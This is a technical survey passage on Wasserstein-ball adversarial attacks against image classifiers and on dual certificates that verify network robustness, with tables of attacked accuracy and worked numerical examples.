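Wegel, Assion and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness*, shrink the problem by describing a change as the net intensity moved between adjacent pixels. A 28 × 28 image has 1,512 such flows, while a full transport plan has 614,656 entries. The derivative of the loss with respect to a flow from pixel i to its neighbour j is gⱼ − gᵢ. The image in the running example has three flows with derivatives (0, 0, 1), so a gradient step moves intensity only from pixel 3 to pixel 4.

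After each step, the attack projects the flows so that their total absolute change stays within the budget, measured in city-block distance, and no pixel value falls below zero. Pixel values have no upper limit. A standard convex solver computes the projection.

With both attacks limited to 30 iterations, this one was about 160 times faster per image than projected Sinkhorn, but its adversarial examples lay about 1.2 times as far from the originals. Wegel and colleagues call these first experiments, and they did not evaluate the attack thoroughly or compare it with the attacks of 2020. An attack that needs larger perturbations than projected Sinkhorn gives a poor upper limit on robust accuracy, so this one is probably best used as a quick first pass.

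### Cost of one iteration

The solvers for transport plans all repeat a simple pass over the plan. The table shows how the computation in one pass grows with n, the number of pixel values, and k, where the transport window is k × k pixels.

| Solver | Full plan | With a window | Exact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn | n² | nk² | no |
| Exact projection | n² log n | nk² log k | yes |
| Linear step with entropy | n² | nk² | no |

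For MNIST and the usual 5 × 5 window, n² is 614,656 and nk² is 19,600. The window matters more in large pictures, because the amount of computation grows with n instead of n². It allowed Wu and colleagues to attack 224 × 224 pixel images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in what they describe as the first Wasserstein attack on that dataset.

On a P100 card, one pass of exact projection was five to seven times faster than one of projected Sinkhorn on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about twice as fast on ImageNet, although the growth rates suggest it should be slower. Part of the reason is the Lambert function, which took 26% to 32% of projected Sinkhorn's running time in a separate test. The linear step was two to three times faster than exact projection. These ratios depend on the hardware. On an RTX 2080 Ti, projected Sinkhorn was slightly faster per pass than exact projection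 on ImageNet.

Exact projection also takes fewer passes. On MNIST at radius 0.1, it averaged 15, compared with 92 for projected Sinkhorn with the settings of Wong and colleagues. Because each pass is also faster, one exact projection is about 30 to 40 times faster overall.

### Attacked accuracy on ordinary networks

Wu and colleagues attacked three networks. Two were the ordinary networks that Wong and colleagues had used, with accuracies of 98.89% on MNIST and 94.76% on CIFAR-10. The third was a standard ImageNet network that correctly classified 72% of their 100 test photographs. All attacks used a 5 × 5 window and Euclidean cost. The projected Sinkhorn column shows the best result over several entropy weights. "Repaired" means that the final images also stay within the upper limit on pixel values.

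| Images | Radius | Projected Sinkhorn, not repaired | Exact projection, repaired | Frank-Wolfe, repaired | Exact projection, not repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 95.2% | 63.4% | 67.5% | 42.6% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 82.3% | 13.3% | 16.9% | 4.2% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 58.2% | 1.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 89.9% | 30.3% | 33.5% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 65.6% | 3.4% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
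| ImageNet | 0.005 | 38.1% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison gives the older attack two advantages. Wu and colleagues had no efficient way to bring its images within the limit on pixel values, so they let the images exceed it, and they also tuned the attack's entropy weight. With the weight that Wong and colleagues had used, CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0.005 was 85.7%. The fair comparison at that radius lifts the pixel limit for both attacks, which gives an accuracy of 65.6% under the older attack and 0.2% under the newer one.

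Wong and colleagues needed a radius of 0.1 to reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3%. Exact projection does about the same at a radius of 0.005. The networks had not changed, so using the 2019 curve to estimate their robustness at small radii would have greatly overstated it.

Exact projection usually beats Frank-Wolfe by a few percentage points, after some tuning of its step size.

### How Hu and colleagues broke the trained network

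Wong and colleagues had also trained networks on images produced by their attack. Apart from the dimming trick, Hu and colleagues broke these networks with two changes to the gradient step. First, they used a larger step, which may change one pixel by up to 6% of the image's total intensity. Second, they stepped along the gradient itself, which changes pixels with larger derivatives more. The 2019 attack used only the sign of each derivative, so it changed every pixel by the same amount before the projection.

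The radii below are on the common scale, and the CIFAR-10 ones assume 3,072 values per image.

| Trained network | Radius | 2019 attack | Larger steps | Larger steps along the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.064 | 100% | 94% | 68% |
| MNIST | 0.13 | 94% | 88% | 39% |
| MNIST | 0.26 | 91% | 69% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 82% | 55% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.065 | 81% | 23% | 9% |

Both changes help, and the direction accounts for most of the improvement at the smaller radii. The attack's added strength comes from the new steps, not the constrained projection. On an ordinary MNIST network, the average radius needed to change the prediction was 0.443 for the 2019 attack. The constrained projection raised it slightly to 0.460, as one would expect from a smaller perturbation set, and adding the new steps lowered it to 0.135.

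This attack is harder to compare with exact projection, since neither group tested the other's method. The two look close on ordinary MNIST networks, where linearly interpolating the repaired accuracies of Wu and colleagues gives an average breaking radius of about 0.13. On the trained MNIST network, exact projection seems far stronger. It leaves 1.1% of images correctly classified at radius 0.1, while this attack appears to leave roughly half, based on the figures of Hu and colleagues. But the two tests may have used different images, since Hu and colleagues report 100% accuracy at the smallest radii, while Wu and colleagues find that the network classifies only 97.28% correctly without any attack.

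### Training against the stronger attacks

Wu and colleagues then trained networks against their Frank-Wolfe attack, at radius 0.3 on MNIST and 0.005 on CIFAR-10. The table compares these networks with the ordinary ones and with those of Wong and colleagues. Each attacked accuracy is the lowest under any of the three attacks, counting only repaired images for the two newer attacks. The small and large radii are 0.1 and 0.5 on MNIST, and 0.001 and 0.005 on CIFAR-10.

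| Images | Trained against | No attack | Small radius | Large radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | no attack | 98.9% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| MNIST | projected Sinkhorn | 97.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| MNIST | Frank-Wolfe | 95.8% | 92.5% | 59.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | no attack | 94.8% | 30.3% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | projected Sinkhorn | 81.7% | 72.4% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Frank-Wolfe | 82.6% | 76.8% | 56.8% |

On MNIST, the network trained against the weak attack, projected Sinkhorn, did much worse at radius 0.1 than one without such training. Wu and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, because its accuracy against that attack was still at least 93.8%. On CIFAR-10, training against projected Sinkhorn did help, and training against the stronger attack helped more, without a further loss of ordinary accuracy. The stronger attack may not account for all of the gain, because the training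 radii also differed. Wong and colleagues let their training radius grow to 2.1 on MNIST and 0.38 on CIFAR-10, whereas Wu and colleagues found that training collapsed on MNIST at 0.4 or 0.5.

One result shows that an attack can fail without any obvious sign. Against the MNIST network trained on projected Sinkhorn, repaired Frank-Wolfe leaves 4.8% of images correctly classified at radius 0.1 and 39.6% at radius 0.5. Robust accuracy can't rise with the radius, since the larger ball contains the smaller one, so the attack must be missing adversarial images at 0.5. Without the repair, accuracy at that radius falls to 0.0%, so the search was finding images that fooled the network, and the repair then made them harmless. Running an attack at several radii is an easy way to catch this.

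Hu and colleagues also trained networks on their own attack. On MNIST, the new network kept 81% accuracy at radius 0.13 and 67% at 0.26, compared with 39% and 8% for the earlier trained network. On CIFAR-10, it kept 52% at radius 0.033 and 43% at 0.065, and stayed at 43% up to a radius of about 0.5. The attack had probably stopped using the extra budget, since it would be surprising for a network to lose no accuracy while the radius grew eightfold. If so, the 43% is weak evidence of robustness at the larger radii.

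### Later work, 2022 to 2026

No attack published between 2022 and 2026 appears to improve on those of 2020 for this perturbation set. Some later work reuses the first attack. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022), which tries to recover the original image from an attacked one, generates its Wasserstein examples with the 2019 settings, a radius of 0.1 and at most 400 iterations. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples on Univariant Time Series Data* (2023) extends the projected gradient attack to time series.

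Other attacks with "Wasserstein" in their name search a different set. The W-PGD attack in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) and the attacks in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* shift the distribution of the data and measure the change in each image with an ordinary norm.

*Machine Learning Adversarial Attacks using Partial Sinkhorn Optimization* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2025) is the closest in method. It gives every image its own transport plan between pixels and solves for the plans with Sinkhorn-type updates. But every move between two different pixels has a cost of 2, however far apart they are, so the transport cost is the ℓ₁ distance between the images. The budget also limits the average change over the dataset, as in a distributional ball. The attack beat the fast gradient sign method, a one-step attack, on synthetic data and MNIST,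 but this doesn't show how it would compare with exact projection onto a Wasserstein ball.

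## Maximising a linear function over the Wasserstein ball

A dual certificate requires the linear maximum, the highest value of a linear function over the Wasserstein ball, or at least a provable upper bound on it. In convex analysis, this maximum is called the support function of the ball. Wong and colleagues point out that certificates based on duality extend to any new perturbation set over which this maximisation problem can be solved.

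### From a transport plan to a single price

Give each pixel j a weight cⱼ, so that an image z has the score Σⱼ cⱼzⱼ. Leaving aside the upper limit on pixel values for now, the problem over transport plans is:

maximise Σᵢⱼ cⱼΠᵢⱼ
subject to Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ = xᵢ for every i, Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ ≤ δ and Πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, where δ is the budget.

Take any number λ ≥ 0 and any plan that meets these constraints. The unspent budget, δ − Σᵢⱼ CᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ, is never negative, so adding λ times that amount can't lower the score:

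Σᵢⱼ cⱼΠᵢⱼ ≤ λδ + Σᵢⱼ (cⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)Πᵢⱼ ≤ λδ + Σᵢ xᵢ maxⱼ (cⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)

The second inequality holds because pixel i has only xᵢ to send, and no part of it can earn more than it would at the best destination. Call the right-hand side D(λ). It is an upper bound on the linear maximum for every λ ≥ 0, and by the duality of linear programs the lowest of these bounds is exact:

linear maximum = min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ), where D(λ) = λδ + Σᵢ xᵢ maxⱼ (cⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)

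λ is the penalty for moving one unit of intensity by one pixel. This penalty replaces the budget constraint, so the attacker can choose the best destination for each pixel separately. The dual has a single unknown, λ, instead of one for every pair of pixels. Wu and colleagues derive the same dual for their linear step. The proof of duality in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) also starts by penalising transport, with probability in place of intensity.

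### The running image

With weights c = (0, 1, 3, 0), the earlier image x = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1) scores 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6 before the attack. The attacker has a budget of 0.2 and wants to move intensity to pixel 3, which has the highest weight. Moving a unit there from pixel 4 gains 3 over a distance of 1, moving one from pixel 2 gains 2 over a distance of 1, and moving one from pixel 1 gains 3 over a distance of 2, or 1.5 per pixel travelled.

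A greedy attacker starts with the move that raises the score most per unit of budget. Moving all 0.1 of the mass from pixel 4 uses half the budget and adds 0.3 to the score. The other half is enough to move 0.1 from pixel 2, which adds 0.2. The new image is (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0), with a score of 2.1.

To show that no other plan does better, set λ = 2. At that price, intensity at pixel 1 does best by staying where it is, with a value of 0. Intensity at pixel 2 is worth 1 whether it stays or moves to pixel 3. Intensity at pixel 3 is worth 3, and intensity at pixel 4 is worth 3 − 2 = 1 after moving to pixel 3. The bound is therefore

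D(2) = 2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.1,

which equals the greedy score, so the greedy plan is optimal. Other prices give valid but looser bounds:

| λ | Intensity worth moving to pixel 3 | Cost of moving it | D(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all of pixels 1, 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 1 | all of pixels 1, 2 and 4 | 0.7 | 2.5 |
| 2 | all of pixel 4, with a tie at pixel 2 | 0.1 to 0.5 | 2.1 |
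| 3 | none, with a tie at pixel 4 | 0 to 0.1 | 2.2 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 2.4 |

If the classifier makes a mistake once the score reaches 2.15, only λ = 2 in this table certifies the image.

A single value of λ also gives a bound for every radius δ, because δ appears only in the term λδ. At λ = 2 the bound is 1.7 + 2δ, which is below 2.15 whenever δ is under 0.225. The verifier can find this threshold without solving the problem again for each radius.

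### The largest slope of the weights

The price λ = 3 has a simple meaning. It is the largest slope of c, the greatest difference in weight between two pixels divided by the distance between them, which here occurs between pixels 3 and 4. If the price equals the largest slope L, no move earns more than it costs. Every maximum in D(L) is then attained by leaving the intensity in place, and the bound becomes

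D(L) = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + Lδ.

In the example, the bound is 1.6 + 3 × 0.2 = 2.2. It also follows from Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, which *On the Wasserstein distance and the Dobrushin uniqueness theorem* (2023) treats as a finite linear program. Under this duality, the Wasserstein distance between two images is the largest difference in score that weights with slopes of at most 1 can produce. Dividing c by L gives such weights, so the score can't change by more than L times the distance.

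The slope bound is loose in the example because it assumes the attacker can use the whole budget at the best rate. Pixel 4 holds only 0.1, so the attacker gets that rate for only half the budget. The bound is exact for budgets up to 0.1.

In the distributional problem, the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) shows that the largest slope can be the best dual multiplier for worst-case expected losses when a tiny amount of probability may travel arbitrarily far. An image has edges and a fixed supply of intensity at each pixel, so a smaller multiplier often gives a better bound. Counting only slopes for moves that start at a pixel with some intensity improves the bound with little extra computation. Black pixels add nothing to D, however steep the weights around them are, and most of an MNIST image is black.

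### Searching for the best price

The function D is convex and piecewise linear. Its slope at λ is the budget δ minus the transport cost of the plan that sends each pixel's intensity to its best destination for that λ. Bisection therefore works as it does for exact projection, by comparing that cost with δ. Wu and colleagues prove that the optimal λ is at most twice the largest absolute weight divided by the shortest distance between two pixels.

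In the example that limit is 6. Bisection between 0 and 6 tries 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875 and 2.0625, and the last gives a bound of 2.106. The search can stop at any point and keep the lowest bound it has found. D rises by at most δ for each unit of λ, so its value at the upper end of the final interval exceeds the linear maximum by at most the interval's width times δ. With a budget δ of 10, typical of an MNIST digit at radius 0.1, and a width of 0.0001, this excess is at most 0.001.

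The best value of the dual variable can also be found exactly. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Zhong and Ye, 2026) studies sequential decisions under uncertain probabilities, using a method that repeatedly solves the same linear program. For each pixel (in that paper, each state), the best destination changes only at certain values of the dual variable. With n pixels there are at most n(n − 1) such values in total, and listing and sorting them takes on the order of n² log n operations. The best value is either 0 or one of these.

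Zhong and Ye also recover an optimal plan by mixing the plans for λ just below and just above its optimal value. In the example, where that value is 2, the plan just below moves everything from pixels 2 and 4 at a transport cost of 0.5, and the plan just above moves only pixel 4 at a cost of 0.1. Mixing one quarter of the first with three quarters of the second gives the greedy plan, which has a cost of exactly 0.2. It splits the intensity of only one pixel, pixel 2, moving 0.1 and leaving 0.3. Yue, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2020), in *On Linear Optimization over Wasserstein Balls*, prove that if the original distribution sits on N points, some optimal distribution sits on at most N + 1. Their proof counts the constraints of the linear program, and the same count shows that, for any image, some optimal transport plan splits at most one pixel.

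Each evaluation of D must take the maximum over all destinations, including those outside the small window that attackers use. For intensity at pixel i, the solver can skip destinations farther than (max c − cᵢ)/λ without changing D, because the transport penalty exceeds any possible gain. At λ = 2, this distance for pixel 1 is 3/2, so only pixels 1 and 2 need checking as destinations.

### A wrong price harms the attack more than the proof

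A small error in the dual multiplier can push an attack over budget, as the tie in the Frank-Wolfe example showed. Here, the plan at a multiplier of 1.999 uses two and a half times the budget, while the plan at 2.001 stays within it but achieves an objective value of only 1.9. The bounds at these multipliers, 2.1003 and 2.1001, are both correct and almost exact.

A verifier that needs only the bound doesn't have to recover a transport plan, whereas an attacker has to produce an image inside the ball. A poor choice of λ can make the bound too loose to prove robustness, but the bound is still valid as long as λ is nonnegative and the maximum covers every destination that could affect it.

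### Conjugate Sinkhorn and the value of a smoothed plan

Wong and colleagues propose solving the linear problem with a simpler version of projected Sinkhorn, which they call the Conjugate Sinkhorn iteration. They add γ times the entropy of the plan to the score. The optimal plan then has the same exponential form as in projected Sinkhorn, except that the linear objective fixes βⱼ at cⱼ/γ:

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ + (cⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)/γ − 1)

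This removes the update that needs the Lambert function but leaves the updates for αᵢ and for the multiplier on transport (here λ/γ) unchanged.

An implementation has to account for a sign difference between the paper's main text and its appendix. The main text maximises −Σⱼ yⱼzⱼ for a given vector y, so the weights c are −y. The appendix that derives the iteration minimises the same expression before adding the entropy term, so c is y there.

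Substituting the update for αᵢ into the plan gives the same formula as in the linear step of Wu and colleagues, so both methods solve the same smoothed problem, but they find the multiplier on the Wasserstein constraint differently. Wu and colleagues tried Newton's method, but it sometimes failed to converge because the smoothed dual still bends sharply and a Newton step can overshoot, so they chose bisection. Conjugate Sinkhorn uses Newton steps to update the multiplier and may also fail to converge when γ is small. Wong and colleagues derive conjugate Sinkhorn but report no experiments with it.

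The more serious risk for a proof is treating the smoothed plan's score as the maximum. The plan produces an actual image in the ball, so its score is only a lower bound on the linear maximum, and a certificate needs an upper bound. In the running example with heavy smoothing (γ = 1), the dual variable converges to about 2.90 and the plan scores 2.00. If the classifier makes a mistake at a score of 2.05, a verifier that took 2.00 for the maximum would certify the image, even though the greedy attack reaches 2.1.

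The simplest remedy is to evaluate the exact dual at λ = 2.90. This gives D(2.90) = 2.19, which is a valid bound whether or not the iteration has converged. Replacing each maximum in D with the smooth function γ log Σⱼ exp((cⱼ − λCᵢⱼ)/γ), which is never smaller than the maximum, gives a valid but looser bound of 2.42.

Bounding the entropy term also gives an upper bound on the linear maximum, if the solver has found the exact optimum of the smoothed problem. Spreading a pixel's intensity over n destinations raises the entropy by at most xᵢ log n, so the smoothed plan's score is below the linear maximum by at most γ log n times the total intensity. In the example this allowance is log 4, or 1.39, and the resulting bound of 3.38 is worse than the one at λ = 0. With γ = 0.001, 784 pixels and a total intensity of 100, the allowance is 0.67, which is still large if the largest weight is 1. A single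 evaluation of D will usually give a better bound.

A smaller γ brings the plan's score closer to the linear maximum. Wu and colleagues cite results showing that the error shrinks exponentially. At γ = 0.1 the score in the example agrees with 2.1 to four decimals, but it is slightly too low to serve as a bound.

### Which attack solvers are useful in a proof

The linear step of Frank-Wolfe can be reused directly with a change of sign. Wu and colleagues minimise Σᵢⱼ HᵢⱼΠᵢⱼ, where H is minus the gradient of the loss, so a verifier sets Hᵢⱼ = −cⱼ and evaluates D at the dual variable the step returns. If the certificate requires the minimum of a linear function, the verifier negates the function's weights, finds the maximum, and negates the result.

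Euclidean projection finds the valid plan nearest to a given table, so its dual bounds a squared distance rather than a score. Repeated projected gradient steps on a linear function approach its maximum from below, so they don't supply the upper bound either. The multiplier from a projection, divided by the step size, can still serve as a guess for the multiplier in D, and this guess becomes optimal when the steps converge.

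The guess can be poor before that. In the earlier projection example, with weights (0, 0, 0, 1) and a budget of 0.1, one step of size 0.2 gave a multiplier of 0.08. The corresponding dual variable is 0.4, which gives an upper bound of 0.46 on the linear maximum. The actual maximum is 0.2, and the optimal dual variable is 1.

| Solver | What it finds | What a proof can take from it |
|---|---|---|
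| Projected Sinkhorn | an approximation of the nearest image | at best a rough guess for λ |
| Exact projection | the nearest plan | a guess for λ, good after convergence |
| Frank-Wolfe linear step | a smoothed maximiser, by bisection | a good λ if γ is small |
| Conjugate Sinkhorn | the same maximiser, by Newton steps | a good λ if γ is small and the steps converge |
| Bisection on D | a price close to the best | a bound close to the linear maximum |
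| Search by Zhong and Ye | the best price and an optimal plan | the exact linear maximum |
| Largest slope | a price, without a search | a valid but often loose bound |

### Adding the upper limit on pixel values

So far the attacker could pile any amount of intensity onto one pixel. If no pixel may exceed a limit u, which is 1 for ordinary images, the plan must also satisfy Σᵢ Πᵢⱼ ≤ u for every j. Each of these constraints gets its own multiplier μⱼ ≥ 0, a charge for delivering a unit to pixel j. The same argument as before then gives

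D(λ, μ) = λδ + u Σⱼ μⱼ + Σᵢ xᵢ maxⱼ (cⱼ − μⱼ − λCᵢⱼ).

In the running example no pixel comes near 1, but a limit of 0.5 would rule out the greedy image, where pixel 3 holds 0.6. The attacker can still move 0.1 from pixel 4 to pixel 3, which is then full. The best use of the remaining budget is to move 0.1 from pixel 1 to pixel 2. The new image is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), with a score of 2.0. Setting λ = 1 and μ = (0, 0, 1, 0) proves that this is optimal:

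D = 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.0

Setting every μⱼ to 0 gives back D(λ), which is still a valid bound, but its best value here is 2.1 instead of 2.0.

The projections by Hu and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues use the same kind of multipliers, but they need nearly exact values, or the resulting image exceeds the limit. A proof can use any non-negative values, so a verifier can run an alternating search like the one in Wu and colleagues' repair step and stop after a few rounds.

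The extra work is most likely to be worthwhile on MNIST. When Wu and colleagues ran exact projection on 100 digits at radius 0.5 without the limit, the brightest pixel reached 4.1, and in one image 15.8% of the intensity was above the limit.

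## Using the linear maximum in a dual certificate for a network

A network's margin isn't a linear function of the image, so the linear maximum can't bound it directly. In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, Wong and Kolter (2017) instead find a linear function that lies below the margin everywhere in the perturbation set. If the minimum of that function over the set is positive, the margin is positive throughout the set.

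### Replacing each ReLU by straight lines

Take a network with one hidden layer. For an altered image z, hidden unit j receives the input hⱼ(z) = Σᵢ wⱼᵢzᵢ + bⱼ and outputs max(hⱼ(z), 0). The margin over one rival class is

m(z) = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼ max(hⱼ(z), 0),

where aⱼ is the unit's output weight for the true class minus its weight for the rival, and a₀ is the same difference between the output biases.

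The verifier first needs hidden-unit bounds, which are numbers ℓⱼ and uⱼ with ℓⱼ ≤ hⱼ(z) ≤ uⱼ for every z in the set. In the first layer hⱼ is linear in z, so its linear maximum and minimum give the exact bounds. If uⱼ ≤ 0, the unit outputs zero throughout the set and drops out. If ℓⱼ ≥ 0, the unit passes its input on unchanged and is already linear. Only the undecided units, with ℓⱼ < 0 < uⱼ, need an approximation. Between ℓⱼ and uⱼ, two parallel lines enclose the ReLU:

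sⱼhⱼ ≤ max(hⱼ, 0) ≤ sⱼ(hⱼ − ℓⱼ), where sⱼ = uⱼ/(uⱼ − ℓⱼ)

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, at heights 0 and uⱼ. The lower line must pass through the origin and can have any slope from 0 to 1. Wong and Kolter give it the same slope as the upper line, so that every weight arriving at the unit gets the same multiplier regardless of its sign.

A lower bound on the margin needs the upper line wherever aⱼ is negative and the lower line wherever it is positive. Set sⱼ = 0 for units that are always off and sⱼ = 1 for units that are always on. Substituting the lines into the margin then gives

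m(z) ≥ k − Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ, with
cᵢ = −Σⱼ aⱼsⱼwⱼᵢ and
k = a₀ + Σⱼ aⱼsⱼbⱼ − Σ aⱼsⱼℓⱼ,

where the last sum runs only over undecided units with negative aⱼ. To compute c, the verifier scales the output weights by the slopes and passes them backwards through the hidden weights. Backpropagation computes a gradient in the same way, except that its slopes are always 0 or 1, depending on which units are on at one particular image.

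The margin is therefore at least k minus the linear maximum of c over the perturbation set. For a Wasserstein ball, k − D(λ) is a valid lower bound on the margin for any dual variable λ ≥ 0. The set affects the certificate only through the linear maximum and the hidden-unit bounds, which in a one-layer network are also linear maxima and minima.

### A network with two hidden units

This example uses the running image x = (0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1), a budget of 0.2, and a network with two hidden units. The units have weights (0, 1, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0), and each has a bias of −1.9. The margin is 0.3 minus the sum of their outputs.

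The linear maximum for the weights (0, 1, 3, 0) is 2.1, as before, so the first unit's input is at most 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2. The attacker minimizes this input by moving 0.2 of intensity from pixel 3 to pixel 4, which lowers the score from 1.6 to 1.0 and the input to −0.9. The second unit is the mirror image of the first and x is symmetric, so both inputs lie in [−0.9, 0.2] and both units are undecided.

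The slope of the lines is 0.2/1.1 = 2/11, or about 0.18. Both output weights are −1, so the verifier uses the upper lines and bounds the sum of the outputs by

(2/11)(h₁ + h₂ + 1.8).

The two inputs add up to 4(z₂ + z₃) − 3.8. The attacker maximises this by moving 0.1 from pixel 1 to pixel 2 and 0.1 from pixel 4 to pixel 3. These moves use the whole budget and produce the image (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). Then z₂ + z₃ = 1, so h₁ + h₂ is at most 0.2 and the sum of the outputs is at most (2/11) × 2.0 = 0.364. The certified margin is 0.3 − 0.364 = −0.064, which is negative, so the proof fails.

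The image is still robust. If only one unit is on, it outputs at most 0.2. If both are on, their outputs sum to h₁ + h₂, which is also at most 0.2. The true lowest margin is 0.1, which the attacker's image (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) attains.

When the calculation is repeated for other budgets, the certificate succeeds up to about 0.183, while the first adversarial example appears at 0.25. To reach 0.183, the verifier has to recompute the hidden-unit bounds for each budget. The bounds for a budget of 0.2 remain valid for smaller budgets, but with them the certificate succeeds only up to 0.1125. The earlier shortcut, in which one value of λ gives a bound for every radius, is therefore less useful for a network than for a single linear function. Wong and Kolter search for the largest certified radius with Newton's method, recomputing the bounds at each step, and need five or six steps per image.

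### The attacker's linear function and the verifier's

The Frank-Wolfe attack also maximises a linear function over the ball, but it takes its weights from the gradient of the loss at the current image. These weights work well when the loss is close to linear over the distance the attack is meant to cover. Otherwise the linear function can be badly wrong elsewhere in the ball, but the attacker only wastes a step, because the attacker still runs the real network on the final image. A verifier has no such final check, so its linear function must be a true bound at every image in the set, including those never run through the network.

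In the two-unit example, both hidden inputs are −0.3 at the original image, so both units are off and the gradient of the margin is zero. An attacker who starts there gets no direction from the gradient and would have to start from another image in the ball. At (0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0), for instance, the first unit is on and the gradient gives the correct weights, (0, 1, 3, 0).

| Method | Lowest margin in the ball |
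|---|---|
| Gradient at the original image | 0.3 |
| True value | 0.1 |
| Certificate with straight lines | −0.064 |
| Hidden-unit bounds alone | −0.1 |

The last row assumes that both units output 0.2 at the same time. Both units depend on the same image, and the attacker has one budget for both. The straight lines improve on the last row because they keep some of this connection.

### Networks with many layers

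Deeper networks need the same backward pass, repeated at every layer. Suppose layer l multiplies its input by a matrix Mₗ and adds a vector bₗ, and a ReLU follows every layer except the last, layer L.

1. Start with a vector ν_L that is −1 at the true class, 1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere.
2. Multiply νₗ by the transpose of Mₗ to get one number for each unit of the layer below.
3. Multiply each of these numbers by the unit's slope s, which is 0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ), to get νₗ₋₁.
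4. Repeat down to the input, where M₁ᵀν₁ is the weight vector c.

The certificate is then

margin ≥ −Σₗ bₗ·νₗ + Σ ℓₗⱼ max(νₗⱼ, 0) − max over z in the set of Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ,

where the second sum runs over the undecided units of all hidden layers. Wong and Kolter write this out for an ℓ∞ ball, for which the last term is Σᵢ cᵢxᵢ + ε Σᵢ |cᵢ|.

Bounds on the first layer's hidden units come straight from the weights. For each second-layer unit, the verifier computes an upper and a lower bound with the same certificate, treating the unit as if it were the network's output. It then uses these bounds for the third layer, and so on. Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, whose architecture Wong and colleagues used for their Wasserstein attack on MNIST, has two convolutional layers and a further layer of 100 units. Its dimensions imply that the convolutional layers hold 3,136 and 1,568 units. With 4,804 hidden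 units in total, the verifier needs up to 9,608 linear maximisations per image before it bounds the margin itself. With the full transport plan and 20 bisection steps for each dual multiplier, this takes roughly 10¹¹ elementary operations. A graphics card can probably do these in seconds, so computing time is not the main obstacle to a Wasserstein certificate on a network of this size.

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, extend the certificate to networks whose layers also receive input from much earlier layers, and to activations other than the ReLU. They derive a backward rule for each type of layer and chain the rules together. The rule for a linear layer is exact, so all the looseness comes from the activations. They state the theorem for norm balls but note that other input sets are possible. To train larger networks, they estimate sums such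 as Σᵢ |cᵢ| from random projections, which relies on the linear maximum over the ℓ∞ ball being a norm of the weights. That estimator doesn't work over a Wasserstein ball, where the linear maximum is the minimum of D.

In its original ℓ∞ setting, the certificate is useful mainly for networks trained to minimise the certified bound on the loss. On an ordinary MNIST network at ε = 0.1, Wong and Kolter measured 18.3% accuracy under attack and 0% certified accuracy. After training with the bound, these rose to 95.9% and 94.2%. On a small network that recognises human activities from sensor data, at ε = 0.05, the same training raised accuracy under attack from 36.2% to 78.5% and certified accuracy from 18.4% to 78.1%.

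### The Lagrangian version

In *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) reach a similar certificate by keeping the ReLUs as they are and relaxing the equations that connect the layers.

For one hidden layer, treat each hidden input hⱼ as a free variable between ℓⱼ and uⱼ. It should equal Σᵢ wⱼᵢzᵢ + bⱼ, so subtract a multiplier τⱼ times the discrepancy from the margin. For a genuine image the discrepancy is zero and the margin doesn't change. Minimising over all combinations of z and h, including the inconsistent ones, can only give a lower value. Every choice of τ therefore gives a valid bound:

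m(z) ≥ a₀ + Σⱼ τⱼbⱼ + Σⱼ min over hⱼ of (aⱼ max(hⱼ, 0) − τⱼhⱼ) − max over z in the set of Σᵢ cᵢzᵢ, with cᵢ = −Σⱼ τⱼwⱼᵢ

The problem now separates into smaller problems. Each hidden unit contributes a minimum over one variable, which for a ReLU is attained at ℓⱼ, 0 or uⱼ. The image appears only in the last term, which is again a linear maximum. Dvijotham and colleagues separate the problem in the same way at every layer of a deep network. Each unit's minimum is still over one variable, so they can also handle smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

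Setting τⱼ = aⱼsⱼ recovers the certificate of Wong and Kolter. A verifier can then improve τ step by step, since the bound is concave in τ. For a Wasserstein ball, it can replace the last term by D(λ). Because D is jointly convex in the weights and λ, the verifier can search over τ and λ together instead of solving for the best λ after every change in τ.

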